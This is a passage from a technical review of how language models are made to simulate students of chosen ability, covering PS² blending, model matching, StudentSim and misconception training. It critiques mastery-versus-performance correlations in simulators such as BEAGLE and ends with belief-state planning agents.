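
Here z stands for the scores and p for the blending ratio. At p = 0 the text comes only from the weak model, and at p = 1 only from the strong one.

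Suppose only two tokens are plausible at some point, the right answer and a common wrong one. The strong model scores them 4 and 1, and the weak model scores them 1 and 2. With two options, the probability of the right answer depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

The strong model's gap of 3 gives a probability of 95%, and the weak model's gap of −1 gives 27%. At p = 0.5, the blended scores are 2.5 and 1.5, which gives 73%. At p = 0.25, both scores are 1.75, which gives 50%.

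In the experiments, the blended model always took the token with the highest score, so the student in this example would always be wrong when p is below 0.25 and always right when it is above. This means p determines which questions the student gets right, unlike a mastery probability, which gives the chance of success on each question.

The strong model was a Llama with 3 or 8 billion parameters, and the weak one had 1 billion. Liu, Wen and colleagues trained the weak model on wrong solutions written by GPT-4o, so they didn't need work from real students. Some solutions contained conceptual errors and others procedural ones. When asked for 12 ÷ (−4), a version trained only on conceptual errors ignored the minus sign and answered 3, while a version trained only on procedural errors multiplied instead and answered 48.

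Adding random noise to the strong model also lowers its accuracy, but its answers look less like students' answers than the full method's do. On a set of short science questions, the distance from real students' answers was 44.2 with noise, 36.9 with the weak model without error training, and 32.9 with the full method. On another measure of similarity, the version without error training did slightly better than the full method, so most of the benefit may come from using a small model rather than from the error training.

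To match a test score, Liu, Wen and colleagues try evenly spaced values of p on a set of questions and keep the value that gives the accuracy closest to the target. If p = 0.4 gave 57% and p = 0.5 gave 66%, a student who should score 60% would get p = 0.4. Without target scores, they space the students evenly along the scale.

Whether there were three, five or seven levels, the blended students' accuracy rose from each level to the next. Prompting the same Llama models did not produce this ordering, and when the prompt listed what the student knew, the lowest level could score highest. But models this small follow prompts poorly, so the comparison is weak evidence about prompting a strong model. The blended students also better estimated how hard 422 mathematics questions were for real students, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.38 for the best prompt on the 3-billion-parameter model.

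The paper also offers a proof about the distance between the blended model's output and the strong model's. It states that this distance grows with p, which must be a slip, because the distance shrinks as p rises and is zero at p = 1. A smaller distance doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, since the weak model may favour the right answer more strongly on some questions. The correct ordering is therefore an experimental result.

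PS² applies one ratio, p, to the whole model, so it sets only general ability. A developer could choose p separately for each question, using a low value when the question needs a weak skill. That would require labeling every question by skill and calibrating p separately for each skill, and nobody has shown that it works.

### Choosing a model for each student

Que, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *One LLM Does Not Simulate All Students*, leave every model unchanged and assign each student the one that most resembles them. Their pool contains 35 models, from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model answers all 212 exercises from a university database course. A small neural network then estimates a mastery value from 0 to 1 for each of 98 concepts, treating models and real students alike. The system compares these profiles by cosine similarity:

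similarity = (student · model) / (|student| × |model|)

The similarity between two profiles is the sum of their concept-by-concept products, divided by the product of their lengths. The model with the highest similarity plays the student, using a prompt that includes the student's profile and recent answers.

Que and colleagues tested the simulation of 300 students on the last fifth of each student's answers. They measured how often the simulation was right when the student was right, and how often it was wrong when the student was wrong. Their combined score averages the two rates and lowers the result if the rates are far apart.

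| Model | Right where the student was right | Wrong where the student was wrong | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini for everyone | 83.5% | 16.8% | 0.167 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 for everyone | 75.5% | 31.1% | 0.296 |
| Qwen2.5-7B for everyone | 44.9% | 59.2% | 0.446 |
| A matched model for each student | 50.5% | 53.2% | 0.505 |

The matched models have the best combined score, but a program that got each question right or wrong by coin toss would score 0.5. If a simulation's successes are unrelated to the student's, the two percentages add up to 100. They add up to 103.7 for the matched models and 106.6 for DeepSeek, so matching fixed the overall error rate without improving the prediction of which questions a student would miss. In a smaller test on mathematics questions, matching again beat the single models, but its score of 0.455 was below the 0.5 expected from coin tosses.

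Matching didn't put the simulated students in the right order either. Que and colleagues' figures imply that those representing the weakest third of students scored between 48% and 57%, while those representing the strongest third scored between 45% and 48%. The strong students' questions may have been harder, since several single models also did worse on them, but good matching should have compensated for that.

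Two features of the method could explain this. Cosine similarity compares the shape of two profiles, not their overall level, so a student with 0.2 on every concept is a perfect match for a model with 0.9 on every concept. The profiles also come from models answering directly, and a model can behave very differently when it plays a student. Llama 3.2 3B answered 48% of the questions correctly when answering directly, but when playing a student it answered correctly only 12% of the questions that the real student had got right.

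Even with a better measure of similarity, the method could only choose from the combinations of strengths that existing models have. If a developer lowered one skill in a student's profile, the system would either keep the same model or switch to another, which would change the other skills too.

### Training on one student's records

*StudentSim* trains a separate model for each of 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on records pooled from 100 chess players, or from 200 students in each of the other subjects, so that it picked up common mistakes. They then trained a copy on each person's own records (1,000 for a chess player, 153 for a mathematics student and 73 for a learner of English). Replacing the pooled stage with repeated records from a single player reduced the share of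 chess moves predicted correctly from 51% to 46%.

Fidelity measures how well the model reproduces what the person did. In chess, it is the share of the person's moves that the model predicts. In mathematics, it is the share of the person's answers that the model picks from four options. In English, it is how closely the model's essay matches the person's in the number and kinds of errors.

| Measure | Subject | StudentSim | GPT-5.4, prompted |
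| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity | Chess | 0.515 | 0.232 |
| Fidelity | English | 0.562 | 0.514 |
| Fidelity | Mathematics | 0.638 | 0.612 |
| Response to guidance | Chess | 0.907 | 0.719 |
| Response to guidance | English | 0.642 | 0.595 |
| Response to guidance | Mathematics | 0.918 | 0.710 |

The large gain in chess is partly due to extra information. StudentSim's input included five likely moves from Maia2, a program that predicts human play, but GPT-5.4's did not. Maia2 alone scored 0.454, so individual training added about 6 points to that score.

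The real students' answers were correct in 70.6% of the mathematics test records, so a program that solved every problem would score 0.706, higher than StudentSim's 0.638. StudentSim could still be useful if it predicted the students' wrong answers well, but the overall score doesn't show whether it does.

The guidance measure starts from a mistake the person made. The model reads a tutor's message about the mistake and scores a point if it then gives the correct answer. In chess, StudentSim gave the correct answer 99.6% of the time when the tutor explained the error and named the better move, and 76% of the time when the tutor only asked leading questions.

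StudentSim's test rewards a student who always learns, whereas Do and colleagues reward one who learns selectively. The test contains no irrelevant feedback, and every guided example in StudentSim's training ends with the right answer. A model that jumped to the correct answer after any message would get a perfect score, even though its own competence would be leaking into the simulated student. *StudentSim* acknowledges that what the real student would have done after the same guidance is a separate question. Its measure suits the paper's purpose of training AI tutors, which requires checking whether their advice points to the right answer, but it is poor evidence that a simulated student learns as the real one would.

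Individual training can reproduce a real student's uneven profile if the records show it, but it offers no direct way to assign a profile. A developer could edit the mathematics prompt's list of the student's past success on each skill, but the experiments don't test whether the model would follow the change.

### Teaching a model one misconception

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) test skill-specific control most directly, in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*. They wrote a program that generates linear equations of 16 types and solves them step by step, either correctly or with one of 20 documented misconceptions. In one misconception, the student multiplies only the second term in the bracket, so 3(2x + 4) becomes 2x + 12. This can affect only equation types that contain such a bracket.

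After three small models had learned to solve all the equation types with at least 90% accuracy, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained them on a single misconception. The models learned it but also began to fail on equations where it shouldn't matter. Training on one error had lowered their ability more generally, much as a lower p does in PS².

Adding correct solutions to the training data largely solved the problem. For most misconceptions, one correct example for every four flawed ones was enough for the models to recover their accuracy on unaffected equations, and they still applied the misconception where it was relevant 90% to 95% of the time. This comes close to what Yuan and colleagues ask of a valid simulation.

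Training on ten misconceptions together avoided this damage. As the models learned to reproduce the errors, their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that seeing many kinds of error helps a model distinguish them from correct work. But such a model keeps its full competence, and the request determines whether it uses it. It reproduces errors better than a model given only a prompt, but it could still reveal knowledge it is supposed to lack if a conversation drew it back to solving the problem.

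Both kinds of training need worked steps. When the examples contained only the final wrong answer, the models reproduced the misconception less than 30% of the time, and less than 1% for the bracket error above, however many examples they saw. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which step was wrong, and school records often contain only answers. StudentSim's mathematics records also lack working, which may be one reason for its modest fidelity in that subject.

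Getting enough data is another obstacle. With 80 examples of each of the ten misconceptions, the models learned only one to the 90% standard. A class of 20 to 30 students would rarely supply 80 examples of each. A program can generate unlimited examples for linear equations, but few subjects have such a complete catalogue of errors.

### One skill low and the others high

Training on misconceptions is the only method shown to give a model a chosen weakness while preserving its other abilities, and so far only for linear equations.

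| Method | Can it lower one chosen skill? | Data | Access to the model | Readability of the state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PS² | No, one ratio covers everything | Generated errors, and test scores for calibration | Token scores from two models with the same vocabulary | One number, easy to read |
| Matching students to models | No, it selects an existing mix of skills | Each student's past answers, and every model's answers to the exercises | Ordinary use | A value for each concept |
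| StudentSim | Only by copying a student who has that gap | Pooled records, and 73 to 1,000 records per person | Weights | Mostly hidden in the weights |
| Training on one misconception | Yes | Hundreds of worked solutions or more, both flawed and correct | Weights | The developer knows the misconception, but it is stored in the weights |
| Training on ten misconceptions | Yes, on request | At least 100 worked solutions for most misconceptions | Weights | The request is readable |

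These methods need access to a model's weights or token scores, which rules out most of the strongest commercial models. They take less computing than one might expect. StudentSim used about 150 hours of processor time on a data-centre chip for the pooled stage, then about 20 hours for individual training, or 20 minutes for each of the 60 people. It is harder to find people with enough recorded work. The 15 learners of English had written an average of 92 essays each, while half of the learners in the same collection had written three or fewer.

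Training a separate model for every skill profile is impractical. BEAGLE tracks 14 skills in its ramp exercise, which would give 16,384 possible profiles even if each skill could only be present or absent. BKT also changes the skill table after every answer. A partial mastery, such as 0.4, is another problem because Liu, Chen and colleagues trained their models to apply a misconception nearly always, rather than only some of the time.

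Machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose chosen knowledge, might suit simulating a student whose knowledge changes. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), the altered models gave more novice-like answers than prompted ones and regained part of the lost knowledge when taught. It is hard to tell whether such a model learned from the lesson or the lesson restored knowledge that unlearning had only hidden. If the knowledge was only hidden, a good hint could restore far more of it than the table allows.

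A more practical design would train one model to act on a readable description. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) does this with descriptions of students that can include misconceptions. It generates its own training examples and checks that the misconception, the reasoning and the answer are consistent. A sampler like An and colleagues' could then use the mastery probabilities to sample whether a misconception applies to a question, and the trained model could work through the error. The table could change after every answer without retraining, and a mastery of 0.4 would affect how often the error was sampled. The model would still be able to solve the problem, though, as in An and colleagues' system.

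## Reading the correlation between state and performance

To show that BEAGLE's table governs its simulated students, Wang and colleagues plot mastery probability against the share of tests that the student's program passes in their appendix. The correlation is 0.89, where 1 would mean that every point lies on a rising straight line and 0 would mean that there is no linear trend. They conclude that the table is more than "decorative state information" and that it keeps the model's latent competence from overriding the gaps in the student's knowledge.

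The correlation between state and performance is the paper's most direct test of adherence. But a correlation of 0.89 can arise even if the state has no control over the agent, and complete control can produce a much lower one.

### What the plot leaves open

Wang and colleagues don't say whether each point in the plot represents a run, a step within a run, one skill, or a group of runs with similar mastery. BEAGLE tracks 12 skills in one of its exercises and 14 in another, and they also don't explain how they combined the skills' separate probabilities into one value.

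The paper gives neither the number of points nor a confidence interval. If the plot had 10 independent points, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.89 would run from about 0.59 to 0.97. With 50 points, it would run from about 0.81 to 0.94.

They also don't name the backbone model or give a separate coefficient for each model they tried. With the same prompts and controller, the share of runs that solved one of the exercises ranged from 0% on GPT-4o-mini to 88% on Gemini 3 Flash. The table could have a strong effect on one of these models and almost none on another.

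Wang and colleagues don't say when they measured mastery, which is their most important omission. Their discussion refers to students "initialized with low mastery probability", which suggests they used the starting value. But BEAGLE's standard settings start every skill at 0.10, and a value that is the same for everyone can't correlate with anything. Starting values may vary in some experiments, since the comparison of tutors used a fixed random seed to give all students identical initial knowledge. If they varied at random here, the correlation of 0.89 is good evidence that the table matters. If the plot shows mastery from later in the run, the correlation has several other possible explanations.

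### Where a positive correlation can come from

Mastery and performance can rise together for four reasons:

- the table influences the code that the model writes;
- the code influences the table, because the system updates mastery from the student's work;
- something else, such as time or an easy exercise, raises both;
- a program draws the outcome from the table, and the model has no say in it.

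The last of these describes An and colleagues' sampler. It doesn't apply to BEAGLE's test results, which come from running the student's program. The other three could all contribute.

In BEAGLE, the code influences the table by design, since BKT updates mastery from the graded code. Passing the tests takes many of the same skills that the table tracks, so a student who passes most of them will tend to end up with high mastery, even if the table never influenced the model's code.

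A calculation with BEAGLE's BKT settings shows how strong this effect can be. It assumes that the model ignores the table completely. Some students apply a skill correctly every time, some never do, and others fall in between. All start at 0.10, and the checker grades three attempts.

| How often the student applies the skill correctly | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
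| Average mastery after three attempts | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

The correlation between the two rows is above 0.99. Individual students would vary around these averages, but averaging over a dozen skills would remove much of that variation. A high correlation would show that BKT measures these students well, as it is designed to do, but not that the table controls them.

Apartsin and colleagues make the same distinction between tracing a student's state and acting it out. BEAGLE does both with one table, so a correlation between the table and the behaviour doesn't show whether the behaviour followed the table or the table followed the behaviour.

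Other simulators have the same ambiguity. *AgentSchool* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates whole lessons and gives each student agent a graph of concepts, with a mastery score for each concept. In a geography lesson run on five backbone models, its students' mastery averaged between 0.20 and 0.37, compared with 0.11 to 0.20 for students from an earlier simulator. But a fixed procedure derives these scores from the classroom dialogue and the simulator's logs, so a student who says more correct things will tend to receive a higher score. Ye and colleagues describe their results as "within-simulator diagnostic validation" and claim only that their agents leave records that are easier to inspect and interpret.

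Mastery and performance could also both rise with time in BEAGLE. The learning step in BKT raises mastery after each graded attempt, even a failed one, while the student gets more chances to repair the program. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share of passing tests fell at about a third of the steps. But if the plot combines early and late steps, some of the correlation may only show that students have both higher mastery and better programs near the end.

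This explanation is more relevant given the first version of the paper, which already reported the 0.89. In one of its two accounts, the mastery updates at that stage were random draws from the table. If so, the code could not have influenced the table, but mastery would still have risen over time, and any improvement in the programs over the same period would have produced a correlation.

The behavioural profile is another possible common cause. The system updates strong students' mastery more often, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash they also solve far more exercises. A plot that combines strong and weak students would show a correlation even if the table had no effect within either group. The same would happen if the plot combined easy and hard exercises, or weak and strong backbones.

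The table probably does influence the code through blocked skills. Tests that need a blocked skill should fail more often, while the skill's mastery stays frozen. This would put a group of points with low mastery and few passing tests in the lower left of the plot, and such a group can produce a high correlation by itself. That would be real control, but only on-off control, and it wouldn't show that a student at 0.6 does better than one at 0.4.

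BEAGLE's labels could separate these explanations, using records that Wang and colleagues presumably already have. The prompt describes every value from 0.3 up to 0.7 as "partial", so the model receives the same description of a skill at 0.35 as at 0.45. BEAGLE's default tutor also gives the same level of help at both values. If students at 0.45 still pass clearly more tests than students at 0.35, the prompt's wording can't be the reason, and probably either the code is influencing the table or something else is influencing both. If performance instead stays flat within each label and jumps at 0.3 and 0.7, control is the more likely explanation.

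Wang and colleagues also write that simulated novices would behave like experts without this alignment. Their ablation suggests otherwise, since the students struggled about as much without BKT as with it.

### A high correlation with very little control

An and colleagues' experiment shows how little a high correlation can mean. An and colleagues took an ordering score from Benedetto and colleagues and applied it to the three students whose ability is the same across all topics:

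M = r(L, I) − P

L is the list of the three accuracies, from the near-expert to the struggling student. I is an ideal pattern of 1, 0.5 and 0, and r is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. P is a penalty for any neighbouring pair in the wrong order, equal to the square root of the difference between their accuracies. If the order is right, P is zero and the score equals r.

| Method | Near-expert | Average | Struggling | Range in points | Ordering score |
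| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona prompt | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 3.2 | 0.90 |
| Level from 1 to 5 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 89.7% | 9.0 | 0.88 |
| Skill list, model predicts the student | 100% | 89.4% | 86.5% | 13.5 | 0.95 |
| Sampler | 85.2% | 57.8% | 44.1% | 41.1 | 0.98 |

The persona prompt hardly changed the model's behaviour, but its correlation is close to the sampler's. The numbered level produced nearly three times the persona's range and still had a lower correlation. This happens because a correlation ignores the size of the changes. If all three accuracies moved ten times closer to their average, the correlation would stay the same.

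With only three students, the score contains very little information. Any three accuracies in the right order correlate with 1, 0.5 and 0 at 0.87 or more, even if two are tied. A model that answered every question correctly for the near-expert and average students but missed one out of 377 for the struggling student would score 0.87. Within the range from 0.87 to 1, the score depends only on how evenly spaced the accuracies are. An and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't distinguish a wide spread from a narrow one, and they treat the accuracies themselves as stronger evidence.

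The slope, which is the change in accuracy divided by the change in mastery, is more informative. The near-expert's average mastery is about 0.92 and the struggling student's is about 0.20, a difference of 0.72. The persona prompt changed accuracy by 0.032, which gives a slope of 0.04. The sampler changed it by 0.411, which gives 0.57. The two methods have similar correlations, but the sampler's slope is about thirteen times as large. BKT with BEAGLE's settings predicts a slope of 0.75 for a single skill.

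A high correlation can also hide large errors. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that used GPT-3.5's answers to estimate how hard each question was. The estimates correlated with the real difficulties at 0.83, but their typical error was 1.90, even though the real difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. If the difficulties were spread evenly over that range, rating every question as average would have given a typical error of only about 1.2.

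Zhou and colleagues' own results also show why it helps to report both measures, since the error can fall substantially while the correlation barely changes. With no student profile, Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning on ranked the fraction questions poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.24 and a typical error of 6.31. With randomly chosen profiles, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell to 1.30. When they instead drew the profiles in the proportions found among real pupils, the correlation rose only slightly, to 0.90, but the error fell by almost a third, to 0.90.

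### A low correlation with complete control

The correlation between state and performance is not a reliable measure of how much the state controls the agent. In An and colleagues' system, the sampler determines every outcome and the language model only explains it, yet the correlation is much lower than BEAGLE's.

They calculated the correlation in two ways. First, for each statement in the curriculum graph that at least three questions require, they paired each student's mastery of the statement with that student's error rate on those questions. This gave 525 pairs, 105 for each of the five students, and a rank correlation of −0.459, so lower mastery went with more errors. Second, they compared the lowest mastery among all the statements a question requires with whether the student answered correctly. That correlation was 0.318 over all 1,895 answers.

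Several features of the sampler lower these correlations. A question usually needs more than one statement, so a student can know one of them well and still fail because of another. The lowest mastery in the chain may belong to a definition, which doesn't affect the answer. Slips and lucky guesses add noise. Even without these complications, a single right or wrong answer can't correlate very highly with the probability that produced it.

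Suppose an agent follows its state perfectly, so that a state of p gives a right answer with probability p. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The outcome then rises with p on average, and its covariance with p equals the variance of p. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

r = sd(p) / √[mean(p) × (1 − mean(p))]

If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its standard deviation is 0.289 and its mean is 0.5, so the correlation is 0.289 / 0.5, or 0.58. This is the highest correlation such an agent can be expected to reach, even though only the state affects its success rate.

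The correlation falls quickly when the states are similar to one another. An and colleagues' average student has mastery values spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.058. If each value gave the success rate on a one-step question, the correlation would be 0.12. A researcher who found this might well conclude that the agent was ignoring its state, even though the agent was following it exactly.

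Guesses and slips further lower the maximum possible correlation. With BEAGLE's settings and mastery spread evenly from 0 to 1, a student who behaved exactly as BKT predicts would show a correlation of 0.44 between mastery and single answers.

An agent can exceed this ceiling, but only by departing from its state. Suppose an agent always answers correctly when p is above 0.5 and always incorrectly when p is below 0.5. With p spread evenly from 0 to 1, its correlation is 0.87, compared with 0.58 for an agent that follows the probabilities. The higher correlation makes it look much more adherent, even though it treats a probability of 0.51 as certain success and 0.49 as certain failure.

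Averaging has an even larger effect. If the researcher averages n independent outcomes for each value of p before calculating the correlation, the formula becomes

r = sd(p) / √[var(p) + mean(p × (1 − p)) / n]

For p spread evenly from 0 to 1, this simplifies to √[n / (n + 2)]. The same perfectly adherent agent has a correlation of 0.58 with single outcomes, 0.89 when each point averages eight outcomes and 0.91 when it averages ten. So it matters that Wang and colleagues don't say what a point in their plot represents. A test pass rate is already an average over the tests for one program, although those tests aren't independent.

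An agent that barely responds to its state can also look highly adherent with enough averaging. Suppose its success rate rises only from 50% to 60% as mastery goes from 0 to 1. If each point averages 1,000 outcomes, the correlation is 0.88, because averaging reduces the noise around the trend without making the trend steeper.

Something similar happens when researchers simulate whole classes. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, the agreement between simulated and real pupils' results improved as the simulated class grew, mostly before it reached 100 pupils. A larger class gives a steadier average, but the individual simulated pupils don't match their descriptions any better. For the same reason, correlations from two studies are comparable only if both studies averaged over similar numbers of answers and covered a similar range of states.

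### Scattering the errors at random

A simulator can also match the number of questions a student gets wrong without matching which ones. An and colleagues check for this with a random-error control. For each student, it makes as many errors as the sampler but picks the questions and the wrong options at random.

The control is given only the number of questions each student should miss. Its accuracy is almost identical to the sampler's for every student, as intended, and its ordering score is 0.979, compared with 0.982 for the sampler. Neither measure can therefore show that a student misses questions because of what it doesn't know.

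The two methods differ in where the errors fall. An and colleagues examine this for the student with weak basics, whose profile is weakest on linear equations in one variable, and the student with weak advanced topics, who has mastered that skill but not the other four. Both comparisons therefore set questions on one-variable equations against all the others. The table shows how many percentage points higher each student's error rate was on one-variable equations than on the other skills.

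| Method | Weak basics | Weak advanced topics | Difference between students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampler | +21.7 | −7.9 | 29.6 |
| Random-error control | +6.2 | −0.1 | 6.3 |
| Skill list, model predicts the student | +1.0 | −3.0 | 4.0 |
| Skill list, model plays the student | −0.3 | −1.0 | 0.7 |

The control rules out the possibility that any simulator with enough errors would show the sampler's pattern. But differences between the questions could still explain it. If one-variable equations needed fewer steps, for example, every student would make fewer errors on them, whatever their profile.

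The last column, which An and colleagues don't calculate, removes most of that problem. An easy group of questions should lower the first two columns by about the same amount, so it has little effect on the difference between them. By this measure, changing the profile moved the sampler's errors by almost 30 points, compared with about 6 for errors placed at random.

The result for weak advanced topics is less convincing by itself. The sampler's gap is only 7.9 points, and the random control produced a gap of 6.2 points for the other student. Repeating the random placement a thousand times would show how often chance produces a gap of at least 7.9 points.

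An and colleagues didn't apply the random-error control to the correlation of −0.459. They say the measure works only for their own method, since the baselines have no mastery value for each statement. But the control copies the sampler's students, so they could have paired its errors with the same mastery values. The result would probably have been negative too, because shuffling errors within each student doesn't change the differences between students. Everywhere, the near-expert has high mastery and few errors, while the struggling student has low mastery and many errors.

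Part of the −0.459 therefore reflects differences between students rather than between the statements a student knows and those the student doesn't. Calculating the correlation separately for each student would remove this part. But for the three students with even ability, the correlation would be weak under perfect control too, because their mastery values cover such a narrow range.

A similar control would work for BEAGLE. Wang and colleagues could take students with the same backbone, exercise and behavioural profile, swap their mastery tables in the analysis, and recalculate the correlation with each student's results. If the tables differ mainly in their overall level, the researchers could also shuffle the values among the skills within each table. A student who fails the tests that need trigonometry should match a table with a low trigonometry value better than one with the same average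 but low values elsewhere. This would test whether the table and the errors correspond skill by skill, but it wouldn't show which caused the other.

### Setting the state instead of observing it

Testing whether the state affects performance requires an experiment in which the researcher sets the state. The researcher assigns each mastery value at random before the run, so that it can't depend on the exercise, the backbone or the student's earlier work, and then holds it fixed, so that the student's answers can't change it. Any systematic relation between state and performance must then be due to the state's effect on performance.

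Zhou and colleagues came close to this. In one of their conditions, each simulated pupil had a 50% chance of having each skill, and the pupil's skill profile stayed the same throughout. Their correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 are therefore much better evidence of control than BEAGLE's 0.89, even though the numbers are similar.

But those correlations compare average scores. With 32 possible profiles, each average covers about 17 pupils and 250 answers, so a high correlation is easier to reach than it would be for individual pupils. The correlations also use total scores, and a pupil could get the expected total while missing different questions from those their profile predicts. Because each skill was assigned at random, the same data could show how each skill affects the answers to each question. Zhou and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could check this.

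Assigning skills at random sometimes creates unlikely pupils, such as one who can borrow from a whole number but can't do basic fraction subtraction. Such pupils make the simulated class less realistic, but they help test whether the assigned state controls the simulator. In real pupils the two skills usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which one a simulator is responding to.

Apartsin and colleagues also chose the state themselves. They tried every combination of retained and forgotten skills, so no skill went systematically with another. They propose a measure of spillover that compares two conditions:

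influence of i on j = accuracy on j when i is forgotten − accuracy on j when no skill is forgotten

This value should be strongly negative when i and j are the same skill and close to zero when they are different. The comparison with a student who has forgotten nothing is useful because the model may be bad at a skill even without being told to forget it. If it answers only 60% of fraction questions correctly with nothing forgotten, a score of 60% with fractions "forgotten" means that the instruction had no effect.

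Their overall controllability score averages the accuracy on retained skills with the error rate on forgotten ones, counting each skill equally. A perfect match scores 1. A score of 0.5 means no control, because a model that ignored the profile and answered everything correctly would average 0.5 over all the combinations.

BEAGLE already has much of what such an experiment needs. Wang and colleagues held everything else constant when they compared tutors, and they could do the same while varying only the table. They would have to freeze the whole table, as BEAGLE already does for blocked skills, and remove the tutor, because its hints depend on the mastery values. It would also make sense to run the test with and without the blocking instruction, which may account for most of the effect.

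Exchanging tables between students would then directly test whether the table causes their weaknesses. Suppose student A has low mastery of trigonometry and high mastery of loops, and student B has the reverse. They exchange tables and start a new exercise, so that mistakes in a half-finished program don't carry over. A should now have trouble with loops and B with trigonometry. If each student keeps its old weaknesses, something other than the table must be responsible.

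Researchers could then report three results for each skill. The first is the slope, with BKT's 0.75 as the target for BEAGLE, or a separate target for each label if the prompt shows the model only labels. The second is calibration, which compares the actual success rate with the one the state predicts. BKT predicts 27.5% at a mastery of 0.10, 57.5% at 0.50 and 87.5% at 0.90. An agent that scores 20 points too high at all three values has the right slope and a perfect correlation, but it is too competent throughout. The third is error placement, which a simple model of the success rate on skill i can capture:

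success(i) = a + b × mastery(i) + c × average mastery of the other skills

An agent that follows its table has a large b and a c near zero, while one that just becomes weaker overall when its table looks weak has a large c. Some questions need several skills, so researchers should either use questions that need only one or include all the required skills in the prediction.

The number of runs needn't be large. If BKT is right, a student with a mastery of 0.3 should succeed 42.5% of the time and one with a mastery of 0.7 should succeed 72.5%. If each run gives one independent result for the skill, about 40 runs at each level would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The same runs can also test every skill, because each run can give every skill its own random mastery value. Wang and colleagues' experiment with 440 runs was already several times larger.

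Ambati and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They changed only the table, and their pupil's accuracy rose from 5% to 68%. They didn't choose the tables at random, but the increase was large, and the pupil's earlier replies couldn't have caused it because they were no longer in the prompt.

A useful test for BEAGLE would be to give the same random tables to all six backbones. If the table alone determines performance, each model should show a similar slope and similar success rates at every level of mastery. If the slopes are similar but stronger models have higher success rates, the table controls the differences between students while the backbone still sets their general level. A developer could correct for this by recalibrating the table for each new model. If the slope shrinks as the models get stronger, the table is losing its influence and recalibration won't be enough.

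## Agents that plan with an explicit belief state

A planning agent's belief state is a set of probabilities for what the agent cannot see. It is meant to help the model choose better, unlike a simulated student's table, which is meant to hold the model back. The danger is that the model ignores a belief state that is better than its own judgement.

A bad move alone doesn't show that the model ignored the belief, since it may have used the belief and miscalculated. But designers of planners have an advantage over designers of simulated students, because the evidence that misleads a planner is often a long log of past events in the prompt, which they can leave out.

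### Two doors and a tiger

In a classic puzzle from planning research, one door hides a tiger and another hides treasure. Opening the treasure door gains 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time.

At first, each side has a probability of 0.5. Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. Bayes' theorem then gives:

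P(left) = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

Opening the right-hand door now would gain 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so it is better to pay 1 point and listen again. If the second sound also comes from the left, the calculation starts from 0.85:

P(left) = (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.97

Opening the right-hand door now has an expected reward of about 6.7 points. If the second sound had come from the right, the belief would have returned to 0.5. Opening a door is better than listening once the agent is more than 90% sure, which happens when it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other.

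A complete update also accounts for changes in the world. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, but opening a door ends the round and places the tiger at random, so the belief returns to 0.5. BKT works in much the same way. Its two hypotheses are that the student has the skill or lacks it, and the change in the world is the learning step.

The belief contains everything in the history that is needed to choose the best action. Hearing "left, left" and hearing "left, right, left, left" both lead to a belief of 0.97, so an ideal agent would act the same way after either, though a language model that reads the two logs might act differently.

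### Keeping the belief outside the model

In *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), ordinary program code updates the belief. At each step, the code combines the old belief with the last action and observation, then writes a new prompt for the model. For the tiger puzzle, the prompt contains the points, the possible actions, a probability for each door to four decimal places, and an instruction to choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward. It never includes the log of past sounds.

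They prove that if two histories lead such an agent to the same belief, it has the same chance of taking each action after either one. This follows almost directly from leaving the history out of the prompt. The theorem doesn't guarantee good actions, since a model that always opened the left-hand door would also satisfy it.

The experiment tested the design by comparing three versions of a GPT-4o agent. The first received only the latest sound. The second, a plain-language tracker, wrote a sentence about its belief and read it back at the next step. The third received the exact belief from the engine. Every game began with one free sound.

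| What the model received | Correct door | Average number of listens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest sound | 32 of 40 | 0 |
| Its own belief in plain language | 32 of 40 | 0 |
| Exact belief | 38 of 40 | 1.45 |
| Exact belief, second run | 21 of 25 | 1.28 |
| Exact belief, more random word choice | 21 of 25 | 1.00 |
| Belief fixed at 0.5 | 1 of 25 | 19.04 |

The model with the exact belief usually listened again before opening a door, while the other two versions always opened one at once. Chattopadhayay and Halder conclude that an agent benefits from a belief expressed as probabilities, and that a belief in words is not enough. Their comparison doesn't isolate that difference. The prompts for the other two versions never mention that the sounds are 85% reliable, whereas the engine builds that figure into its probabilities. The tracker also used about 250 tokens per decision, compared with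 about 460 for the version with the latest sound, even though the tracker's prompt was longer, so it probably did much less reasoning before it acted.

The advantage is also uncertain. In the main run, the version with the exact belief averaged 3.06 points, against −12.00 for each of the others, but the 95% interval for its average runs from −4.41 to 8.24. In the second run, its success rate fell to 84%, close to the 80% for the versions without the exact belief.

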